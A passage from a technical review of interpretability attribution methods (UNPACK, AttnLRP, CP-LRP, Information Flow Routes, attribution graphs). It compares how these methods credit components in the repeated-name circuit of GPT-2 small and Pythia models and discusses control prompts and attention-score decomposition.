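| "Carol", for "Carol" | 23.9 | 54.5 | 73.9 | 7.2 |
| "Carol", for "Bob" | 8.7 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 7.2 |

The paper combines the last three rows into one measure:

$$E = \frac{c(\text{Carol} \to \text{Carol}) - c(\text{Bob} \to \text{Bob})}{c(\text{Carol} \to \text{Carol}) - c(\text{Carol} \to \text{Bob})}$$

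In this formula, $c(\text{Bob} \to \text{Bob})$ refers to the second "Bob". An $E$ of 0 means the second "Bob" gets full credit for copying, and an $E$ of 1 means suppression has cancelled that credit. UNPACK gives 1.09, AttnLRP 0.89 and CP-LRP 0.67. $E$ is undefined for Information Flow Routes, because "Carol" gets the same score for both names.

CP-LRP gets 0.67 even though it freezes attention, probably because the stored attention weights already reflect the suppression. The S-inhibition heads reduce the name movers' attention to "Bob", so the name movers copy little from the second "Bob" and its credit falls. A token's score can therefore reflect the effect of the suppression, even though CP-LRP gives no token credit for causing it.

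Chen and colleagues point out that nobody knows the correct value of $E$, so a higher value doesn't make a method better. In GPT-2 small, UNPACK also gives the second "Bob" a positive score for predicting "Bob". From that prompt alone, an analyst would conclude that the word supports the wrong answer. The suppression is visible only in the comparison with "Carol". In three of the five Pythia models, the score is clearly negative without any comparison, reaching −39.6% in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. In the other two it is slightly positive.

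### First-layer heads and control prompts

UNPACK's component scores also need to be compared with scores on control prompts. In the backward pass from the name movers, with all three branches combined, five first-layer heads together received 55% of the credit, while the strongest S-inhibition head received 1.5%. The same five heads received 61% on control prompts, even though no name is repeated there.

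Chen and colleagues suggest that first-layer components act like a constant that the model adds whatever the task. These components appeared among the influences on later heads almost as often on control prompts as on repeated-name prompts, while circuit components in layers 2 to 6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often. On control prompts, the S-inhibition head's share also fell by 59%, and the share that a duplicate-token head in layer 3 received from the S-inhibition heads fell by 95%.

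But a component can be equally active on both kinds of prompt and still be necessary. Wang and colleagues found that the first feed-forward block is the only one whose removal alone seriously harms performance on the task. Two of the three duplicate-token heads are also in the first layer. One of them received more credit from the S-inhibition heads on control prompts than on real ones, so keeping only components whose credit falls on control prompts would discard a head that path patching had identified.

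The later circuit heads may get so little credit partly because UNPACK weights queries, keys and values equally. One route runs from a previous-token head through the keys of an induction head, the values of an S-inhibition head and the queries of a name mover. UNPACK keeps a third of the credit at each of these three steps, so only about 1/27 follows this route, even before it is divided among the components at each step. Nothing about the network justifies using a third. Chen and colleagues tested other settings for the limit on division and another rule for dividing credit within a component, but they report no tests of other branch weights. These weights could matter, since Jantsch and colleagues' scores on this task changed greatly when they varied how much credit went to steering.

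Chen and colleagues say they had no good control prompts for a second known circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41. Ferrando and Voita tried two controls for this task. A starting year ending in 01 left the important heads almost unchanged, presumably because the model still has to choose a higher number. A starting year ending in 00 made the task-specific heads less important. The choice of control therefore partly determines which components appear to belong to the task.

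### Graphs with layers and positions

Ferrando and Voita's method also tracks both components and positions, but in a simpler way. It builds a graph whose nodes are the hidden states at each position and layer, and whose edges are the heads, feed-forward blocks and residual connections that lead from one to the next. Starting from the final hidden state, it moves backwards and keeps only edges whose importance, scored with ALTI's measure, is above a chosen threshold.

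On the repeated-name task, the routes consisted largely of heads that Wang and colleagues had found. The method can include an S-inhibition head because it writes a large vector into the last position, but it can't show that the vector matters for the name movers' queries. Several other heads appeared in the routes for almost every prompt. They disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for control prompts, and so did the previous-token heads, which were important on both kinds of prompt. The method's main advantage is speed. It took 5 seconds for 50 examples, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search based on patching.

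The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues divide the network more finely. Each internal node is a feature at a particular layer and position. These features are interpretable units of a second network trained to imitate the feed-forward blocks. Other nodes represent the input tokens, the output logits and whatever the second network failed to reproduce. A path through the graph can therefore run from a word through identifiable steps to the answer.

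These graphs also hold attention fixed. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but does not explain why the model attended to that token. For a multiple-choice question, it similarly traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but does not show how the model determined that B was correct. The researchers say this makes the graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts.

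Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap by splitting the attention scores themselves. If the normalised vector at the query position $i$ is a sum of parts $f_m$ and the one at the source position $j$ is a sum of parts $g_n$, the score before scaling is

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_m \sum_n (W_Q f_m)\cdot(W_K g_n)$$

This method assigns credit to pairs of parts, so 100 parts on each side give 10,000 pairs. UNPACK avoids pairs by keeping one side whole. In the "Sally" example, the heads that fetch the answer match a search for names, especially names of aunts and uncles, with features at the earlier "Sally". The pairwise method doesn't automatically explain why a head ignored the other positions, which is a drawback for tasks like the repeated-name one that depend largely on suppressing the wrong name.

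To test the explanation, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where certain heads computed their keys. The model stopped answering "Sally" and gave common names for aunts instead. They had to change between 3 and 10% of all heads to get this effect, and they suspect other heads were compensating. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many changes.
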